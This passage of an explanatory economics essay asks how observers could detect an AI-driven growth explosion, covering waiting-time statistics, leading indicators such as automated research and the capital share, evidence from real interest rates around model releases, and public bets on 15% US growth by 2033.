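Here ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of later ones. If each improvement is 5% and ε is 0.39, the value implied by Chan and colleagues' central estimates, then ℓ is 0.019. The arrival rate therefore rises by about 1.9% with each improvement, and the observer needs about 45 improvements. By then software is nine times as good as at the start, and improvements arrive 2.4 times as often.

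The exponent is two thirds because later waits provide more evidence than earlier ones. The fortieth wait differs from the first by about four times as much as the tenth does, and the evidence in each wait grows with the square of that difference. Total evidence therefore grows with the cube of the number of waits. If acceleration is eight times weaker, the observer needs only four times as many improvements.

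| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left until the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | about 45 | about 10 | about 7 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |

*Software quality initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The 5% row uses the approximate rule, and the others are exact.*

An observer needs more observations when progress comes in small improvements, but gets an earlier warning. If progress comes in doublings, the observer becomes confident only after most of the time has passed.

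Real observers would do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that they see every improvement, know the initial rate and the strength of the acceleration, and start watching when it begins. If they didn't know the initial rate, they would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or some 70 instead of 45, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. Also, the model releases and test scores that outsiders see aren't a dated list of equal-sized improvements.

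### Why doesn't the date become clearer as it approaches?

In this model, as the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. After each improvement, the process continues in the same way but faster. The next few waits between improvements make up much of the remaining time, and they are as random as earlier waits relative to their length.

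If each improvement is a doubling and the next one takes 4.5 months on average, the explosion is 19 months away on average, with a 90% chance that it comes in 10 to 32 months. When doublings take one month, the average is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1. That range is much narrower in months, but its upper end is still about 3.3 times its lower end. Smaller improvements make the date more predictable throughout, because many short waits average out.

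Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes a year to prepare must be started while doublings still take at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The assumed starting doubling time of 4.5 months is already shorter than that.

All this assumes that the observer knows ε, which nobody does. Li and colleagues also tried a range of values for *r* based on one of the published estimates. If *r* is above one, the median time until the explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The long delays come from values of *r* only slightly above one, where progress barely accelerates.

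### Which observations should count most?

Nordhaus hoped that economists would use such tests to keep "a running scoreboard". The scoreboard has no agreed thresholds, but the growth models and past data suggest some rough ones. The table ranks six observations by how hard it would be to explain them without the feedback loops that drive the explosion models.

| Observation | Threshold | When it could appear | Innocent explanation |
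|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI automates chip and software research | AI does about 17% of the tasks in both, and progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in spending | Before 2030 | Companies are buying more computing power, or AI does only the easy tasks |
| 2. Elasticities between tasks are near or above one | Computing's share of business income passes its dot-com peak of 4.3% and keeps rising as computing gets cheaper | Around 2030 | Companies are building ahead of demand |
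| 3. Machines build machines | The number of robots doubles every three years or less, without more factory workers | The 2030s | Robots are growing from a small base or with subsidies |
| 4. Productivity rises outside information technology | Output per hour grows by more than 3% a year for five years in industries such as construction and health care | The 2030s | A recovery from a slump, or cuts to surplus staff |
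| 5. The capital share rises fast | At least one percentage point a year for five years | Shortly before or during a takeoff | Market power and higher profit margins |
| 6. Long-term real interest rates are high | Above 5% for a year, while governments and companies borrow less | Years before a takeoff | Fear of inflation or default, or fewer savers |

Automated research comes first because it is both a cause of acceleration and an early sign of it. The 17% figure comes from the four-sector model of Davidson and colleagues, which assumes an elasticity of one between tasks. The second half of the test matters because, with a lower elasticity, AI could pass the threshold and reliance on people could still limit research. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute.

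No company is likely to freeze its spending to find out, so Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chip companies would need to publish similar data, since nearly all the public evidence is about software. Anthropic reports that AI does 26% of the company's research and development. If AI did that share of all software research, growth in the four-sector model could explode once AI also did about 15% of chip research.

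Elasticities come second because they determine how much the remaining human tasks matter. Direct estimates of them depend on assumptions about technical progress. Computing's share of income is an indirect measure, but statisticians can track it. A rising share would be stronger evidence if customers kept buying more computing power after the construction boom ended.

A robot population that doubled every three years would grow by about 26% a year, fast enough for explosive economic growth if robots could do most work. But fast growth in one kind of machine isn't enough evidence by itself, since solar capacity has doubled about every three years for a long time and the world economy hasn't sped up. The doubling of robots would be much stronger evidence if they also did most of the work of mining, transport and factory construction, because otherwise a shortage of workers in those industries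 would limit growth.

Productivity gains outside information technology are harder to attribute to other causes, but growth may already have risen visibly by the time five years of data are in. The capital share can easily change for other reasons, such as market power. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the labor share falls by about one percentage point a year up to 2030, and in their extreme scenario by about four. Market power might explain a fall of one point a year, but a fall of four points a year for several years would be very hard to attribute to it.

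### What can interest rates tell us?

Interest rates might give the earliest warning, because investors who lend money for 30 years have to think about the next 30 years. A real interest rate is one adjusted for inflation. In the simplest theory:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If people expect to be much richer later, they want to save less now, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. With impatience of 1% and a γ of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

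Fear of extinction also raises real interest rates, since there is no point in saving for a future in which nobody is alive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in an effective altruism forum post that later became an academic paper. They pointed out that real interest rates over 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

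Low interest rates are better evidence against confident predictions than against modest ones. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because everyone will be dead or have everything they want. A 30-year bond should then be worth 10% less, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Ordinary economic news can move yields by a third of a point, so nobody could identify a 10% chance from the level of rates alone.

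Real rates have since risen a lot. In August, Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that real rates in the major economies were at their highest in over ten years, and linked the rise to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. The 10-year real yield in the United States was 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The economist Menzie Chinn, in *Is It Real?* (2026), attributes most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February to real rates. That rules out higher expected inflation as the main cause, but it doesn't show that investors expect faster growth.

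Government debt may explain the rise in long-term yields better than AI does. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) used the fall in AI stocks in early November as a natural experiment. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have dropped as investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centers. They hardly moved, which Brooks takes as evidence that large deficits are the cause. The test covers only one week, and other news could have kept yields from falling. Still, it counts against the idea that yields rose because AI companies borrowed heavily or because investors expected AI to speed up growth.

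Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, yields should instead rise if AI progress makes people expect faster growth or extinction.

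Taken literally, the theory implies that investors responded to a typical release by lowering their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) shows that these effects become implausibly large when added up. The original estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points and investors' estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by 3 percentage points. That estimate would have had to be at least 3% to begin with.

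Björkegren also added models whose weights anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around those releases and fell by about as much around the others, so the average effect of all 47 releases was close to zero. The technology is similar in both cases, so the difference may arise because investors care about who will profit from it, or because release dates happened to coincide with other news. With so few releases, it is hard to tell.

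In theory, interest rates could fall even if investors expect faster growth. AI might enrich shareholders and leave workers poorer, so that workers save more and buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi mention that rates could also fall if the very rich save most of their gains, or if AI improves government finances and makes government bonds safer.

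Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised an earlier objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth mainly brings wonderful new products, people may want to save more to buy them later.

Real interest rates are therefore weak evidence about whether growth will accelerate, with higher rates making acceleration slightly more likely. A rise in rates would be stronger evidence if governments and companies were borrowing less at the time, or if it came right after major advances in AI.

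### What would count against acceleration?

Not seeing a sign of accelerating growth is evidence against acceleration only if the sign should have appeared by now. Suppose a sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2035 if growth is going to accelerate, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing the sign by then would raise a 9% probability of acceleration to about 50%, while not seeing it would lower that probability to about 5%.

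The most useful negative evidence would come from places where AI has removed one obstacle and growth hasn't responded:

- AI does nearly all software research, but progress slows whenever computing power grows more slowly. This would suggest that *r* is below one.
- Each new generation of chips takes far more research than the trend since the 1970s would predict. Hardware would then contribute much less to the feedback.
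- AI becomes much cheaper, but people and firms spend a shrinking share of their income on it. This would suggest that weak links are holding.
- Robots can do most factory work at low cost, but their number still takes six years to double.

The five conditions that Moll and Imas list for double-digit growth suggest other possible obstacles. People might spend most of their extra income on land or on services they want a person to provide, or cyberattacks might destroy much of what AI adds. Moll and Imas limit their argument to the next 10 to 15 years, so these obstacles would mostly suggest a delay. To be permanent, an obstacle would have to remain after machines became much better and firms had time to adjust.

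The strongest evidence against acceleration would be a decade in which AI did half of all work and output per hour still grew by less than 3% a year. Most economists would then have been right about how AI affects growth, even if they had underestimated what AI could do. People now use AI for only a percent or two of all work, so that test is still far off. A fall in AI stocks or a bad quarter for productivity is much weaker evidence, since both would happen occasionally even if growth were going to explode.

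### A claim that anyone can check

The bet between Benjamin Moll, William MacAskill and three others on 15% growth by the end of 2033 shows how to turn an expectation into a claim anyone can check. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* settles the bet using the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly, seasonally adjusted estimate of real US GDP per capita.

Growth counts only from the previous peak. If GDP per capita fell by 10% and then rose by 25% within a year, it would be only 12.5% above its old peak, so the fast-growth side wouldn't win. The 15% threshold also removes the statistical problem with smaller changes, because 15% growth is 13 points above trend, more than five standard deviations by any of the measures above. One year of such growth would be enough to show that something extraordinary had happened.

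The bet ends as soon as the bureau publishes a growth figure that meets the condition. If none does, Moll's side wins when the bureau first publishes data for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, however, the bettors will wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. If the bureau abandons the series or the result is unclear, a neutral arbiter will decide the outcome. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet depends on the participants' reputations.

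The bet has since grown. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson the other, and that Moll now stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000.

An older bet uses a higher threshold and a longer deadline. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether either world output or world energy consumption will exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043. Energy is a useful second measure because GDP could understate an explosion in machine output if it made the machines' products very cheap.

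Each bet should change people's estimates of whether growth will ever accelerate by an amount they can work out in advance, though neither can settle the question. Suppose someone gives an eventual explosion a 50% chance, and thinks that if one is coming, there is a 40% chance that growth will reach 15% by the end of 2033. They therefore give the fast-growth side a 20% chance of winning. If that side loses, their estimate of the chance of an eventual explosion should fall from 50% to 37.5%.
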